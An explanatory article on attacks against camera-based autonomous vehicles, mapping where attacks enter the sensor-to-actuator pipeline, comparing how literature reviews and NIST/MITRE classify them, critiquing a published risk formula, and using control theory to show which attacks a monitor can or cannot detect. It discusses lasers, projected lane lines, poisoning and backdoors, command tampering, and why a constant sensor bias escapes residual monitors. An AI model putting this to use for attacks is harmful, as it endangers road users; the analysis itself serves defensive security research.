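# Attacks on camera-based autonomous systems from sensor to actuator: where they enter and how they are classed

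## How a camera image becomes a movement, and where an attack can enter

Many cars, ground robots and drones steer with the help of cameras, and some by camera alone. Light from the surroundings falls on an image sensor, software turns the image into a decision, and motors turn the decision into movement. An attack on such a system is a deliberate change somewhere along this chain that makes the vehicle go the wrong way, react late or stop working. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign, aim a lamp at the lens, alter data on a cable, plant a fault in the software that interprets the image, or send a false steering command to the motors.

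A vehicle's *pipeline* is the chain from scene to movement. An *insertion point* is a place in the pipeline where an attacker's change enters, and a system's *attack surface* is the set of all its insertion points.

### One frame, from light to motor

A single frame of a road with a white lane line passes through much the same stages whichever company built the camera. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in vehicles, sets out these stages in order.

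Sunlight bounces off the paint and enters the lens, which focuses it on the image sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements measure brightness, not colour, so a filter over the grid typically lets only red, green or blue light reach each one. A readout circuit then turns the measurements into numbers. Many sensors do this line by line, with a *rolling shutter*, so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments.

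The sensor chip does some processing itself. It may repair faulty pixels, reduce noise, or merge several exposures into one picture that keeps detail in both dark and bright areas (high dynamic range, or HDR). A serial link then carries the picture to the *image signal processor* (ISP), the unit that prepares raw sensor data for the software. The ISP fills in the colours that the filter blocked at each pixel, corrects colour and tone, and removes more noise. Everything from the lens to the ISP is the *capture path*.

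The processed image is usually too large for the model, so software crops and scales it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, for example, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) keep only the lower half of each frame, where the road is, and shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels. The model, typically a neural network, takes in these pixels and may output a list of objects, the position of the lane, a path or a steering angle. Post-processing clips the output to permitted values and converts it into the right units. A planner chooses a path if the model has not already supplied one, and a controller computes the steering, throttle and brake commands that keep the vehicle on it. The actuators (the motors and brakes) carry out the commands. The *output channel* carries the model's result to the controller and the controller's commands to the actuators.

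### Modular systems and end-to-end models

Vehicles differ in how much of this chain a single neural network covers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical modular design, in which one module detects objects, another forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, and others plan a path and control the vehicle. Engineers can debug or replace each module separately. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on sensors of all kinds, found the same basic modules in cars, ground robots and drones, though they run at very different speeds. A drone keeps itself level mainly with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, in a control loop that can run 400 times a second, or about 13 times for every frame from a camera that takes 30 frames a second. A false image therefore probably reaches a drone's motors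 through the estimated position and the planned path rather than through the stabilising loop itself.

An end-to-end system learns the driving task as a whole. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the commercial turning point in 2024, when Tesla replaced everything between camera and actuators in its Full Self-Driving software with one neural network. The term has since been used more loosely. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many such systems still compute maps and object tracks internally, and that some output a path for a controller to follow instead of a steering angle. They consider these systems end-to-end because the parts are trained together towards the final driving behaviour.

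For an attacker, the two designs differ mostly in the middle of the chain. A modular system passes object lists and paths from module to module, and someone with access to the vehicle's software could alter the data at each handover. Designers can also check the data there. A network that maps pixels straight to steering has no such handovers to attack or check. In both designs, the scene, the camera and the motors are outside the network.

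### How one image affects the next

The pipeline is not a one-way street, because every frame influences the one after it through the camera's settings and through the vehicle's movement.

Software, or sometimes the sensor chip itself, adjusts the camera's settings to the light. The camera controller in *JOCA* (2025) uses the current image to set the exposure time and the gain (the amplification of the signal) for the next one. According to *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025), the usual aim is an average brightness of around 50 per cent of the scale. This keeps the model's input steady. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) reports a test of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, under twelve lighting conditions. The camera images looked similarly bright in all but the two darkest.

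But exposure control always corrects after the light has changed. Conventional methods pick one setting for the whole frame, and *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) notes that feedback updates may lag behind an abrupt change of light, such as when a car leaves a tunnel. An attacker can cause this lag on purpose. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes bursts of light that keep the exposure control from settling, and the vehicle cannot detect objects until it does.

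The vehicle's movement closes a larger loop by changing what the camera records next. If a car drifts to the left, the lane line appears further to the right in the next frame, and a sound controller steers back. This feedback can correct a brief error or magnify it. Guan and colleagues describe how a learned driving policy that strays from the expert's path meets situations that were rare in its training data, makes further errors there, and may leave the route or collide. Recorded video cannot show either correction or magnification, because the recording stays the same whatever the model decides. Researchers need a *closed-loop* test, in which the system's actions affect later camera images.

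### Six insertion points

An attacker can enter the pipeline at six places.

| Insertion point | Part of the pipeline | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Everything in front of the lens | Objects, markings, projected pictures or light |
| Capture path | Lens, sensor, on-chip processing, link, ISP | The working of the camera, or image data on its way out of it |
| Model input | Cropping, scaling and delivery to the model | Pixel values, or the moment at which they arrive |
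| Model | Training data, learned parameters, program code | What the network has learned to do |
| Output channel | Post-processing, planner, controller, command link | Results and commands on their way to the motors |
| Actuator | Steering, drive motors, brakes | How the hardware carries out a command |

The model is the odd one out, because an attacker can corrupt it through its training data long before the vehicle first drives.

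A change often enters at one stage, the insertion point, and causes the first error at another, the *point of effect*. Suppose someone at the roadside points a flickering light at a passing car's camera. The insertion point is the scene, since the attacker has touched nothing in the car. The point of effect is the sensor's readout, because the sensor reads its image line by line. Some lines catch the light and others miss it, so stripes run across the picture. If the same person instead projects a false lane line onto the road, the insertion point is still the scene, but the camera records the line accurately and the first error arises in the model, which treats the light as paint.

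Kühr and colleagues record an attack's entry point separately from the layer in which it takes effect. All but one of the attacks they assign to the sensor enter from the physical world. The exception targets the connection between the sensor and the next processing stage.

Where an attack enters affects which defences can stop it. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) studied pulsed light that falls unequally on the successive exposures an HDR camera merges. The merged picture can come out darker than it would have been without the extra light. This damage occurs before any model receives the frame, so a better-trained model would not prevent it. The defence they tried discards the inconsistent exposure before the merge. It worked in a reconstruction pipeline that they controlled, but they did not test it inside the closed firmware of commercial cameras.

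### What the attacker knows, can reach and brings about

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on the model comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sorts attackers into three levels by how much they know (NIST, 2025). A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the learning system, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A *grey-box* attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the learned parameters. White-box assumptions are strong, and researchers make them mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

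An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. The forms of access NIST lists are control over the training data, the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, as well as permission to query it. Anyone can study an open-source driving model in full without access to any car that runs it, while the person with the lamp at the roadside may control part of the model's input without knowing anything about the model.

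An *evasion* attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model makes a mistake, as the false lane line does. *Poisoning* corrupts the training data or the model's parameters. It can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a sign. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's later input.

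NIST also sorts attacks by what they violate. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce a wrong result, and an attack on *availability* keeps it from producing a result in time. (Privacy is NIST's remaining category. Stealing a model's details does not move a vehicle, but it can supply the knowledge for an attack that does.)

NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to conventional cybersecurity, which supplies two more terms. A *man-in-the-middle attack* alters data on its way between two components. If the altered data are steering commands, the vehicle moves incorrectly even though the model's output was correct. A *denial-of-service attack* delays or drops data, or floods the system with it, so that the system reacts late or not at all. Both kinds of attack can enter at more than one point. For example, Kühr and colleagues also count blinding a camera with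 strong light, which enters from the scene, as a denial of service.

An attack's effect can be measured at the *component level*, such as a detector missing a stop sign in a few frames, or at the *system level*, such as the car driving through the junction. Zhang and colleagues warn that success at the component level does not guarantee harm at the system level, because the error still has to persist through every later stage. The tracking module may fill in a gap of a few frames. *Sensor fusion*, which combines cameras with other sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, may override the camera's result. The sign may also be too far away for the missed detection to matter yet.

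### How far a vehicle travels on an old image

Even without an attack, a vehicle always acts on an image captured earlier. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers one about every 33 milliseconds. If the model needs longer than that to process a frame, frames pile up or the software has to skip some. The total delay from capture to motor can be longer than 33 milliseconds because different stages can work on different frames at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues allow 33 milliseconds for the model on their small vehicle and 100 milliseconds, or three frames, for the whole chain.

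Their vehicle moves at 1 to 2 metres a second, so it travels 10 to 20 centimetres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a vehicle would travel 3 metres. An attack that only adds another 100 milliseconds doubles these distances and requires no knowledge of the model.

Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, timed each stage on a miniature car that sends its images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer. The median delay from capture to motor was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the neural network took 2.5. One frame in twenty took more than 118.7 milliseconds, and the slowest of 528 took 308.1. The radio link that carried commands back to the car caused most of the slow cases. A monitor that detected attacks by the delay they cause would have to distinguish them from ordinary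 Wi-Fi delays, which could easily add 60 milliseconds on this car.

Larger models and heavier vehicles have less time to spare. The driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which has driven a test car through city traffic, takes 99 milliseconds for inference alone. That meets the typical real-time requirement of 100 milliseconds, but if the limit applied to the whole chain, only 1 millisecond would remain for the camera and the motors. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports 32.8 milliseconds for image readout on a physical robot and 15.3 for the response from command to motion. For a remotely driven vehicle, *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a total delay of roughly 500 milliseconds, including about 120 for the camera and an estimated 270 for actuation. At 30 metres a second, the vehicle would travel nearly 12 metres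 during the camera and actuation delays alone.

The 100-millisecond limit is a design figure, and exceeding it does not immediately make a vehicle fail. The miniature car of Couto and colleagues regularly exceeded it and completed twelve sessions without a collision. In a simulated copy of the car, image delays of up to 300 milliseconds never pushed it off the route, although the average error on the most sensitive of four routes grew from 2.5 centimetres to 11 or 12. But the real car drives itself at 0.15 metres a second, so it travels only 4.5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second would travel 9 metres in that time, so the result is weak evidence about motorway driving.

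*SWIFT* (2026) reports a simulation closer to road driving, in which each command took effect 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds after the images it was based on, and the car kept following its previous command in the meantime. A delay of 100 milliseconds lowered the driving results only modestly. The longer delays also made decisions less frequent, down to one a second, so the test cannot separate the effect of old images from that of infrequent decisions.

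## How literature reviews class attacks by place, target and timing

The six insertion points are one way to divide the pipeline. Researchers reviewing the literature have also used three surfaces, four layers or seven dimensions, and they often give the same published attack different names. Some of these differences are only wording, but others determine what a reviewer counts, how dangerous an attack appears, and whether it fits the scheme at all.

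### How the reviewers built their schemes

Kühr and colleagues assigned 42 security papers to four layers that follow the path of the image: the physical world, the sensor layer (from the lens to the sensor's on-chip processing), the data preparation layer (mainly the ISP) and the application layer (everything from perception to control). Four of the papers propose only defences. The other 38 describe attacks, which are grouped into eight classes, mostly by mechanism.

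| Class | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic physical patterns | A projected or displayed picture | 4 |
| Static physical patterns | A sticker, print or 3D-printed object | 7 |
| Targeted light | A lamp that blinds the camera | 7 |
| Invasive environmental influences | Sound or electromagnetic interference | 3 |
| Image processing | A picture that changes when software scales it | 6 |
| Rolling shutter | Light that causes stripes in the image | 7 |
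| Digital distortions | Altered pixel values | 3 |
| Timing | An input that slows perception down | 1 |

The review leaves general research on physical patterns to other surveys, so the seven papers it includes on static patterns are only a small part of the existing research.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks on a vehicle's neural networks that have made the vehicle itself fail. A search of scientific databases for January 2017 to January 2024 returned 9,748 papers. Filtering by journal and conference left 1,125, reading the titles left 83, and reading the abstracts left 30. Following citations in both directions raised the number to 50, and full reading cut it to 21.

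The reviewers kept only papers that describe an attack on a deep-learning model inside a running vehicle, real or simulated, and report what the vehicle did. They then labelled each paper in 12 categories, including the type of vehicle, the model under attack, what the attacker changes, what the attacker knows, and the attack's effect on both the model and the vehicle.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) covers all of a road vehicle's sensors, not only its cameras. It describes 48 studies, chosen from 124 candidates, along seven dimensions: the sensor, the stage of interference, the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, the attack surface, the test environment, and whether the researchers proposed sensor fusion as a defence. It also separates 20 attack methods, which differ in any of three ways: the medium (a patch, an object or a false signal), the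 module they target or the physical principle they exploit. One paper can appear under several methods.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, did not start from a count of papers. They took 16 known points of attack on biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces or fingerprints, and matched them to the parts of a vehicle's vision system. Each point concerned the system's data, its models or its inputs, and these became three attack surfaces. Eight attack vectors target them:

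- Data: poisoning and data theft.
- Models: model theft, logic corruption (altering a model's parameters or structure), membership inference (finding out whether a given example was in the training data) and side-channel attacks (working out secrets from power use or computing time).
- Inputs: evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks.

According to the review, only poisoning, logic corruption, evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks directly damage the system's integrity. The other four attack types mainly leak information.

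The largest of these reviews is *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), who narrowed 1,041 records to 237 papers. Two thirds of these concern computer vision in general. Of the 79 specific to autonomous systems, 19 are mainly about attacks. The reviewers arrange threats in three matrices. The first links attacks to the stages of a model's life, which are data, training and inference (when the model is in use). The second traces them through perception, planning and control. The third links weaknesses in AI design, such as the need for large amounts of data, to the attacker's opportunities and the consequences.

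Besides these reviews, two general vocabularies also class attacks. NIST, whose terms for knowledge and access appear above, separates attacks on training from attacks on a model in use. ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit organisation MITRE, is organised by the attacker's steps. Its "tactics" are the aims of each step, such as reconnaissance, gaining access or causing damage, and its "techniques" are ways to achieve them. Both vocabularies cover all kinds of AI systems, so neither separates a false image that arises in front of the lens from one that arises in the sensor's readout.

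### Sorting by entry or by effect

Classing attacks by where they enter rather than where they take effect considerably changes the picture of the field. Of the 38 attacks that Kühr and colleagues classed, 14 take effect in the physical world, but 32 enter from there. A review can therefore accurately describe the research as spread along the pipeline if it counts by effect, or as almost entirely in front of the lens if it counts by entry.

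Reviews can classify even a simple attack very differently. Boloor and colleagues (2020) drew false lines on a simulated road, which made an end-to-end driving model turn the wrong way. Kühr and colleagues class this as a digital distortion in the application layer, although they list its entry point as the physical world. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe it as painting or sticking markings on the road. A reader looking for road-marking attacks would find it under the second scheme but could easily miss it under the first.

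Reviewers sometimes disagree about where an attack enters. *SlowTrack* (2024), by Ma and colleagues, describes an attack that slows the tracking software by giving it too many false objects to follow. Kühr and colleagues rate the attack as entering remotely through the application layer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the model's input from inside the vehicle's software, for instance with malware. Khan and colleagues list a study by Ma and colleagues on slowing object tracking, evidently the same one, among attacks that manipulate the physical world. These descriptions call for different defences, since securing the software against malware would not stop an attack that uses a pattern on a passing car.

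### Whether outputs and interfaces need a place of their own

Gupta and Passerone list inputs, data, models, outputs and interfaces as assets an attacker might target. They treat only the first three as attack surfaces. They reason that an attacker falsifies an output by deceiving or corrupting the model, and that an attacker who breaks into an interface alters an input on its way to the next component.

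Within perception, this works fairly well, because one module's output is the next module's input. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues met the same ambiguity when classing malware studied by Jha and colleagues (2020), which alters the results of object detection, tracking and sensor fusion. The reviewers group it with attacks that manipulate a model's input. Both descriptions are defensible, because a false detection is an output of the detector and an input to the tracker.

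The reasoning fails for the steering command, because an attacker can alter a correct command on its way to the motors without deceiving or corrupting the model. A man-in-the-middle attack is the closest match among the eight vectors, but Gupta and Passerone define it for the connection between the sensors and the data processing, and count it as an attack on inputs.

This is partly because their review covers only the vision system, which ends where it passes its results to planning and control. Their biometric framework may also have contributed. Its later points of attack include changing a match score and overriding the decision, and they assign both to the model. The decision is the final result in a recognition system, but a car's steering angle still has to reach the wheels.

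Other reviewers give more attention to this part of the chain. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list control separately in their matrix of the vehicle's layers, although they exclude false messages on a vehicle's internal network as a well-studied problem outside vision. In their 2025 review of attacks on sensors, Zhang and colleagues use a graph to trace errors from component to component. Kühr and colleagues put both control and object detection in their application layer, so assigning an attack to that layer does not show whether the image or the command was false.

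Classing the output channel separately seems useful in practice. An attacker who alters commands needs access to the vehicle's software or wiring but no knowledge of its neural network. Making the network more robust cannot help, because the error arises after the network has produced its output.

### Four meanings of timing

Khan and colleagues define the "stage" of an attack as the point when it interferes with perception, but the stages they list are places: the raw input, the processing, and the data before or after fusion. Mixing time and place like this is common, since "timing" can refer to at least four different things.

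#### The phase of the life cycle

An attacker can act while engineers collect data and train a model, which is called poisoning, or after the vehicle has gone into operation, which is called evasion. A backdoor involves both phases, so a scheme that allows only one phase per attack describes backdoors incompletely. Kühr and colleagues' eight classes describe a running pipeline and do not include poisoning. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cover training, but only three of the 21 papers they review involve an attacker who interferes at that phase.

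#### Duration

A sticker on a road sign can affect every car that passes until someone removes it, while a projected picture may last less than a second and leave nothing for an investigator to find. Kühr and colleagues come closest to classing attacks by how long they last when they separate static from dynamic patterns. But they call a pattern dynamic if the attacker can adapt it to the situation, and such a pattern could be displayed for weeks.

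The object used in an attack can also last longer than its effect. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches on road signs that mislead a classifier only when headlights strike them at night. The patch stays on the sign all day but affects each car only briefly. An attack could also degrade perception over months, but Khan and colleagues found no study of gradual degradation among the 48 they reviewed.

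#### Synchronisation with the sensor

Some attacks depend on light that changes in step with the camera's line-by-line readout. Whether the changes fall on the right lines matters more than how long the light stays on. Of the reviewers covered here, only Kühr and colleagues give these attacks their own class. It contains seven papers, as many as any other class in their scheme. The other reviews put these attacks in broader groups such as evasion or signal spoofing.

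Synchronisation can also mean that false signals reach several sensors together. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack in which a false pedestrian appears to both the camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The two signals have to match in time and place, or the fusion software may not combine them into one object. The simulation inserted both signals directly into recorded data, so it tests the fusion software but not whether anyone could produce such signals on a road.

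#### Delay as the intended harm

Kühr and colleagues have a timing class for attacks meant to make the system respond too late, and *SlowTrack* is the only paper in it. Khan and colleagues class slow processing as denial of service, along with blinding a sensor. This grouping makes sense in terms of availability, but the two attacks cause different problems for the vehicle. A blinded camera delivers no useful image, which the software may detect, while a slow tracker delivers outdated results.

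Delay is also something a monitor in the vehicle can measure directly, which makes it useful for classing attacks by their fingerprint. (Elsewhere in computer security, a "timing attack" usually means measuring how long a computation takes in order to extract a secret. Gupta and Passerone list that technique under side-channel attacks, and it delays nothing.)

These meanings of timing are independent of each other. *SlowTrack* acts during operation and aims to cause delay, but does not depend on the sensor's readout. An attack with flickering light may depend on exact synchronisation and cause no delay. A label such as "real-time attack" is therefore unclear unless the kind of timing is specified.

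### One laser attack under seven schemes

*Rolling Colors* (2022) is a useful test case because several reviews include it. Yan and colleagues aimed a laser at a camera to put a coloured stripe in the image, which made recognition software mistake the colour of a traffic light. The laser light enters from the scene, and the first error arises in the sensor's readout.

Kühr and colleagues and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues both labelled the study themselves. Khan and colleagues list a laser-and-camera study by Yan and colleagues that is almost certainly the same one. The other labels in the table follow from each scheme's definitions.

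| Scheme | Place | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kühr and colleagues | Effect in the sensor layer, entry from the physical world | Rolling shutter attack |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | The camera, from outside the vehicle | Evasion through interference with a sensor |
| Khan and colleagues | Sensor surface | Signal spoofing by laser |
| Gupta and Passerone | Input surface | Evasion |
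| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | Perception, at the inference stage | Evasion |
| NIST | Input to a model in use | Evasion that violates integrity |
| MITRE ATLAS | Access through the physical environment | Evading the model |

"Evasion" is the most common label for a rolling shutter attack and probably the least informative. It correctly indicates that the attacker did not tamper with the training data, but it also covers a sticker on a stop sign, which the camera records accurately. In a rolling shutter attack, the camera produces a false record, and only the label "rolling shutter attack" indicates that a designer could intervene in the sensor before any model receives the image.

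Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers on blinded sensors because the failures did not come from a deep-learning model. They kept *Rolling Colors* because a model then misclassified the traffic light. Their scheme therefore separates two attacks that both disturb the camera with light, based on what happens later in the pipeline. This suits their question about neural networks and system failures, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how to protect a camera.

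However, they do record the consequences for the vehicle, which labels from the other schemes, such as "evasion" and "rolling shutter attack", leave out. In the simulated driving system, the car could run a red light and crash, or make an emergency stop and remain there.

Aiming the laser at a different object can change the class again. Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) also studied laser attacks on traffic-light recognition, but aimed the beam at the traffic light instead of the camera. Kühr and colleagues class that study as targeted light in the physical world and give it a risk score of 5, compared with 4 for *Rolling Colors*.

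### Risk ratings under ISO/SAE 21434

These scores use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, which combines how much harm an attack could do with how feasible it is. The standard recommends considering harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, but leaves the weighting to the user. Kühr and colleagues used safety and operation, and added their own criterion of whether the attacker can control the result. Impact ranges from negligible to severe, where severe means life-threatening injuries or the loss of a core function of the vehicle.

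For feasibility, they added up points for the obstacles an attacker faces:

| Obstacle | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for several experts |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 for black-box | 11 for white-box |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools | 9 for several custom-built devices |
| Opportunity | 0 for a range of up to 100 metres | 10 for under 10 centimetres, or for remote access |

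A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and above 24 very low. The standard also includes the time an attacker needs, but the reviewers left it out, so an attack that takes a year to prepare can score the same as one that takes an afternoon.

#### A misplaced bracket

Impact (I) and feasibility (F) each become a number from 1 to 4, and a formula turns them into a risk score (R) from 1 to 5. The formula as printed is:

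R = max(round(I × F / 16) × 5, 1)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so rounding it gives either 0 or 1, and the final score can take only two of the five levels, 1 and 5. *Rolling Colors*, with severe impact (4) and medium feasibility (3), has a fraction of 0.75. That rounds to 1 and gives a risk of 5, but the published rating is 4.

The error seems to be only in the position of the bracket. If the multiplication by 5 comes before the rounding, the formula becomes:

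R = max(round(5 × I × F / 16), 1)

With the corrected formula, *Rolling Colors* gets 3.75, which rounds to 4. The corrected formula also reproduces all 16 cells of the reviewers' risk matrix if 2.5 is rounded up to 3. The published ratings are consistent with it, so the mistake probably affects only readers who apply the original formula themselves. The text also gives the number of rated attacks as 35, but the table lists 38.

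#### Are later stages harder to attack?

The 38 ratings break down as follows, with 1 and 2 counted as low, 3 as medium, and 4 and 5 as high.

| Layer where the attack takes effect | Attacks | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensor | 15 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Data preparation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Application | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Kühr and colleagues conclude that attacks on the data preparation and application layers generally have a greater impact, but are often less feasible because the attacker may first have to break into the vehicle's software. The claim about impact has some support, since all nine attacks on these layers have a major or severe impact, while at least six of the 29 attacks on the earlier layers have only a moderate one. But nine papers is a small sample, and many physical-world attacks also have a severe impact.

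The claim about feasibility depends heavily on the scoring scale. Remote access receives the same 10 points as equipment that must come within 10 centimetres of the target, even though someone attacking over a network need not be near the car. The reviewers' reasoning is understandable, since getting into the software is a serious obstacle, but they assumed the size of that obstacle when they chose the points.

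All five attacks that enter through the application layer receive these 10 points. If remote access received 0 points instead, all five risk scores would rise, one of them from 1 to 4. A score of 0 is the opposite extreme and no more realistic, but the comparison shows that the low feasibility of these attacks comes largely from one judgement about how hard it is to break in. The papers under review mostly did not test how hard that is.

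The points for distance have a related weakness, because they reflect the range at which the original researchers tested their attack. An attack tested on a laboratory bench may score lower than one tested outdoors, even if both would work equally well on a road.

Four attacks received the top score of 5, and all of them use light. Two use projected pictures, one uses a laser on a traffic light and one uses infrared light. Attackers need no knowledge of the vehicle's inner workings, and the attacks worked from several metres away in the published tests.

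Reviewers disagree more about printed patterns. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low and give a printed patch as their example. Kühr and colleagues rate several attacks with printed or displayed patterns as low risk because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model or special equipment. The two reviews seem to be rating different parts of the work, since almost anyone can put up a patch but designing one that works may require white-box access. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues likewise note that changing the surroundings looks easy, but that most of the attacks they collected rely on full knowledge of the model. They consider such attacks less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute.

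### How reliable the labels are

Most of these schemes depend on people reading papers and choosing labels. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report how well that went. At least two of them read each paper, and they met weekly to settle differences. Of 228 labels, about 20 (9 per cent) led to major disagreement, which usually meant that the readers had chosen different categories. About 80 (35 per cent) led to minor disagreement, typically over how to word a category. (The number 228 corresponds to 19 papers with 12 labels each, so it may predate the last two papers.)

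These figures describe the readers' labels before they reached agreement, so they do not mean that 44 per cent of the published labels are wrong. But they show that labelling takes considerable interpretation, and another group with the same instructions might well choose different labels. The percentages also do not correct for chance agreement, which is more likely in a category with two options than in one with ten.

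The attacker's knowledge caused the most disagreement at first, partly because papers do not always state what they assume. This label also strongly affects the risk score. Kühr and colleagues classify *Rolling Colors* as grey-box, which scores 5 points. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues group it with attacks that assume white-box knowledge of the model and black-box knowledge of the rest of the vehicle. If Kühr and colleagues had chosen white-box, the attack would have scored 11 points, its feasibility would have dropped to low or very low, and its risk would have fallen from 4 to 3 or even 1. The two groups define knowledge differently, so neither label is necessarily wrong, but a risk score that can change this much with one uncertain label is a rough guide at best.

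Labels can also vary within a single review. Khan and colleagues discuss projecting pictures onto road signs among the methods that use adversarial patches, but later use the same method to illustrate the difference between a projected signal and a physical sticker.

### What the counts measure

A count of papers shows what researchers chose to study and what reviewers chose to include. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that most of the 21 papers they reviewed attack object detection and tracking, and took this as a sign that these are the vehicle's most vulnerable parts. Their discussion suggests a simpler explanation, which is that researchers already had many ready-made attacks on image-processing networks, and simulators made it cheap and safe to try them on a virtual car. Similarly, the fact that 18 of the papers cover cars and only three cover drones doesn't show that drones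 are safer.

A review's totals depend as much on its rules for inclusion as on researchers' interests. The filter that reduced 9,748 papers to 1,125 selected them by journal or conference before anyone judged their content, although the reviewers later recovered some of the excluded papers by following citations. Only four of these 21 papers are also among the 42 that Kühr and colleagues examined, so where the two reviews reach different totals, they are mostly counting different papers.

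Reviews are more reliable when they describe the quality of the evidence, because they are reporting directly on the studies. Khan and colleagues report that only 15 of their 48 studies include real-world tests, and that few of those cover varied weather or light. This limits how far anyone can generalise from the studies. They also found little or no published work on some paths through the pipeline, and they rightly warn that these gaps do not mean such attacks are impossible.

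In 2024, Kühr and colleagues found no attack that explicitly targeted the processing steps on the image sensor's own chip. Two years later, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues used pulsed light to disrupt one of those steps, HDR merging. HDR cameras had been common in cars throughout that time, and the earlier review found no such attacks only because nobody had published one.

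## What theory says about telling one attack from another

Software that monitors a vehicle for attacks has much less information than a reviewer who labels an attack from the paper describing it. The software has mainly the sensor measurements and the commands sent to the motors. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves by feedback, shows how much these data can reveal about an attack.

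### A vehicle that keeps to its lane

Control theorists describe a system by its *state* (what is physically the case), its *measurement* (what the sensors report) and its *command* (what the controller orders). For a vehicle following a lane, let x be its true distance from the centre in metres, y the distance that the camera software reports, and u the sideways correction that the controller orders. An attacker can add an error s to the measurement or an error a to the command. A textbook version, with k counting the steps, is:

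x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + a

y(k) = x(k) + s

u(k) = −K y(k)

K sets how strongly the controller reacts. At K = 0.5, it orders a correction of half the measured distance at every step.

Once the vehicle has settled, x no longer changes, so the command and the error a must cancel out. That means K y = a, and therefore:

y = a/K and x = a/K − s

Suppose an attacker shifts the measurement by 0.3 metres and leaves the commands alone. The measured distance from the centre settles at zero while the vehicle drives 0.3 metres off centre. If the attacker instead adds 0.15 metres to every commanded correction, the vehicle also ends up 0.3 metres off centre, but the camera software reports the full 0.3 metres. A monitor can therefore detect the displacement in the second case but not in the first.

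The theoretical model has only two places where an attack can enter, s and a, while the pipeline has six. Attacks on the scene, the capture path, the perception model's input and the perception model itself are all represented by s if they produce a wrong distance. Attacks on the output channel and the actuators are mostly represented by a. So even a perfect monitor of y and u could not distinguish a false lane line from malware that shifts the image if both produced the same wrong distance.

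### What the residual adds

A monitor can also predict each measurement and subtract the prediction from the value that arrives. The difference is the *residual*. In the example, the prediction is the previous measurement plus the previous command, and the equations give:

residual = a + (change in s since the previous step)

| Attack | True distance, settled | Measured distance, settled | Residual |
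|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor bias of 0.3 m | −0.3 m | 0 | 0.3 m once, then 0 |
| Actuator bias of 0.15 m per step | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.15 m at every step |

The last two columns show a simple example of a *fingerprint*, the pattern an attack leaves in measurements of the running system. The actuator bias shows up for as long as it lasts, but the sensor bias shows up only when it begins. That moment is easy to miss because real measurements are noisy. Engineers therefore set the alarm threshold above the usual size of the residual, and a bias that builds up gradually may never cross it.

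### Detectable and identifiable attacks

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012; journal version 2013), Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo asked which attacks no monitor could catch, even without noise. They call an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same measurements in normal operation from a different starting state. A missed alarm does not prove that an attack is undetectable in this sense, since the threshold may simply have been too high.

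A constant sensor bias present from the start meets this definition, because an unattacked vehicle that began 0.3 metres further across the lane would produce exactly the same measurements and commands. The actuator bias is detectable because no starting position can explain a residual of 0.15 metres at every step.

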